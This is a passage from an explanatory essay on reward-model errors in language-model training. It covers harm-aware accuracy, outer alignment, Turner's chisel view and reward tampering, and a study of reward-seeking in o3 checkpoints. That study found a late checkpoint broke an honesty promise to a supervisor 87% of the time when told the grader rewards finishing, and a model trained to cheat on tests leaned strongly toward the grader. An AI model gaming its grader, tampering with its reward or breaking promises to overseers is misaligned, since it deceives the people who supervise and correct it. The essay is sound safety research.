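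An experiment tested this on trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between the right answer and the user's, and was wrong 3.1% of the time. The proxy was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. The exact tilted policy for this proxy was wrong 37.7% of the time. Correcting the proxy with 256 labels drawn from the base model left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Finding every possible answer took more than 14,000 draws from the base model, compared with about 450 from the envelope.

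In a more realistic test, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The proxy was a language model that scored how complete each note was, and it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the proxy's scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight notes came from the base model, training on the revised proxy raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%.

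A stronger language model, rather than physicians, provided the labels and the final quality scores. Its scores rose only from 0.651 to 0.658 with the envelope, and fell to 0.563 with notes from the base model. The method therefore prevented harm more than it improved the notes. The theory also assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen set around the proxy, which designers usually can't verify.

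### Accuracy that forgives harmless mistakes

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report ranking accuracy on fixed sets of answers. Shang and colleagues turned their categories of reward error into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Each test example has one preferred answer and one or more worse ones. Ordinary accuracy counts the example as correct if the proxy rates the preferred answer above all the others. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if the proxy rates all the worse answers below the average proxy reward of the policy about to be trained. Training generally makes such answers less likely, so overrating them is unlikely to do harm.

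The same mistake can therefore count against a reward for one policy and not for another. Suppose a proxy gives 0.05 to the poor answer, 0 to the fair one and 1 to the excellent one. The reference policy averages 0.04 under this proxy, so scoring the poor answer above the fair one counts as an error. The stronger model from the earlier example, which gives 2% poor, 90% fair and 8% excellent answers, averages 0.081, so the same mistake does not count.

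Shang and colleagues tested the measure with four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each one three times with each of 13 reward models, and used ArmoRM as the true reward. They checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted which reward models would raise the true reward most. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the results than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually sacrificed less true reward. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

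However, all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, correlations of this size would often arise by chance, so the results for any one language model are weak evidence. The improvement is more convincing because it appeared across several models, datasets and ways of measuring the outcome, although many of these tests used the same reward models.

The choice of test answers also mattered. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, predicted the results of training much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set. Razin and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on other models' answers correlated negatively with the early gain in true reward. No fixed benchmark could predict all training results, because they depend on the policy being trained, while a benchmark score is the same for every policy.

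Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information for any measure based on them to work well. Harm-aware accuracy can also fail on old test sets, if the policy already writes better answers than the ones they contain. A reasonable proxy will then rate nearly all of the test answers below the policy's average, so the measure penalizes almost no mistakes and can't distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

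### Judging a reward by its optimum

Another approach is to look only at the behaviour a reward would produce under perfect optimization. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, defined an objective as "outer aligned" if every model that is optimal under it, with perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned with what people want. If A is the true reward, A, B, C and D all pass this test, because the excellent answer scores highest under each.

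The main argument for this approach is that stronger optimizers come closer to the optimum. A planner that searches deeper, or best-of-N with a larger N, is more likely to find whatever scores highest under the reward. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate internal reward, which would mean that the designer's own reward is good enough for such an agent. A bad optimum therefore matters even if today's training never reaches it, because a better optimizer may.

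Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, argues that this gets the purpose of a reward wrong. In training, a reward or loss function produces a series of updates to a network. Turner compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws all day to collect treats, but the reward still helps teach it to stand.

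Turner also argues that no reward could pass the test in the real world. Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom to act could get a higher number by tampering with the device than by doing the task. Penalizing tampering doesn't solve this, because the agent can accept a brief penalty and then set the reward as high as it likes. If Turner is right, every reward has a bad optimum, and a designer can't use the test to choose among them.

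Some of the results described earlier support the chisel view. The recency bonus helped Sorg and colleagues' agents find food, but it would be a terrible objective to maximize perfectly. Gradient training on C stalls at the fair answer, even though the excellent answer is optimal under C.

In Turner's essay, an imagined defender of outer alignment points out that one reward can be harder to exploit than another even if both are exploitable. Turner replies that such differences disappear under strong optimization, which is the case the defender's approach is meant to handle. That reply is fair if only the limit matters, but it is less convincing for limited optimization, where it matters a great deal whether a policy reaches the proxy's errors after 6 nats or 25. Turner does agree with the defender that a designer can simply reward a chess program for winning, because a program can observe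 a chess game completely and check who won.

Critics have raised two other objections. One is that a policy that chooses actions because they lead to reward would eventually outscore one that tries to do the task. Gradient descent favours higher scores, so it should produce the first kind of policy unless something prevents it. The usual answer is that training can reinforce only what the policy does. An agent that has learned to collect raspberries may never walk through the maze to a more valuable blueberry, and then no update will teach it to want blueberries. But an agent that can predict the effects of its own training could probably also predict the higher reward, and might go for the blueberry on purpose.

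The other, practical objection is that designers have few ways to influence what a network learns, and improving the reward is one of the best. Turner's position is compatible with this, but on his view a better reward is one whose updates lead to better behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to predict that reliably.

People disagree partly because they have different optimizers in mind. A planner or best-of-N computes the reward each time it makes a choice, so its behaviour depends directly on which option has the highest reward. A policy trained by gradient ascent doesn't need the reward once training is over. A later note on Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* limits the essay's argument to policies trained this way, naming PPO and REINFORCE as examples. For these policies, whether the optimum matters depends on what training has taught the network to pursue.

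### What reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue

This is hard to test by watching behaviour alone. A model whose goal is to do the task and a model whose goal is to satisfy its grader (the program or model that scores it) act alike whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader favours one behaviour and the users or developers favour the opposite. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If the model's goal is to satisfy its grader, the two copies should behave differently, each following the preference that its documents attribute to the grader.

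Højmark and colleagues used documents because models often recognize that a preference stated in the prompt is a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

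| Version | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. So the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring a finished task.

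A broader test covered 14 coding evaluations and harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, the model sided with the grader more as the run went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions of the model had simply become better at learning information from documents.

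The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results count against the view that models trained by policy gradients won't come to care about reward. They don't show that a model's behaviour is near the optimum of its reward, or that it would tamper with the device that computes the reward. The method measures how much beliefs about a grader affect behaviour on particular tasks. It can't distinguish valuing approval for its own sake from valuing it as a means to something else. Training may also have reinforced thinking about the grader because it led to higher scores, so the results are compatible with the chisel view too.

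*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explain when this might happen. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment. If 1,000 updates are spread over ten environments, a habit specific to one is reinforced about 100 times, and a general habit up to 1,000 times. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very unlikely, as long as training is varied enough. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of how unlikely reward-seeking was at the start. Højmark and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't test it, because their experiments didn't vary the number of environments.

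If models do learn to pursue what they believe the grader rewards, measures based on the reference policy become less reassuring. Errors on very unlikely answers are usually harmless in a short training run, but a model that reasons about its grader might work out that such an answer would score well and give it without ever having been rewarded for it. The model's beliefs about the reward would then matter too, and the distances, correlations and accuracy scores above don't measure them.
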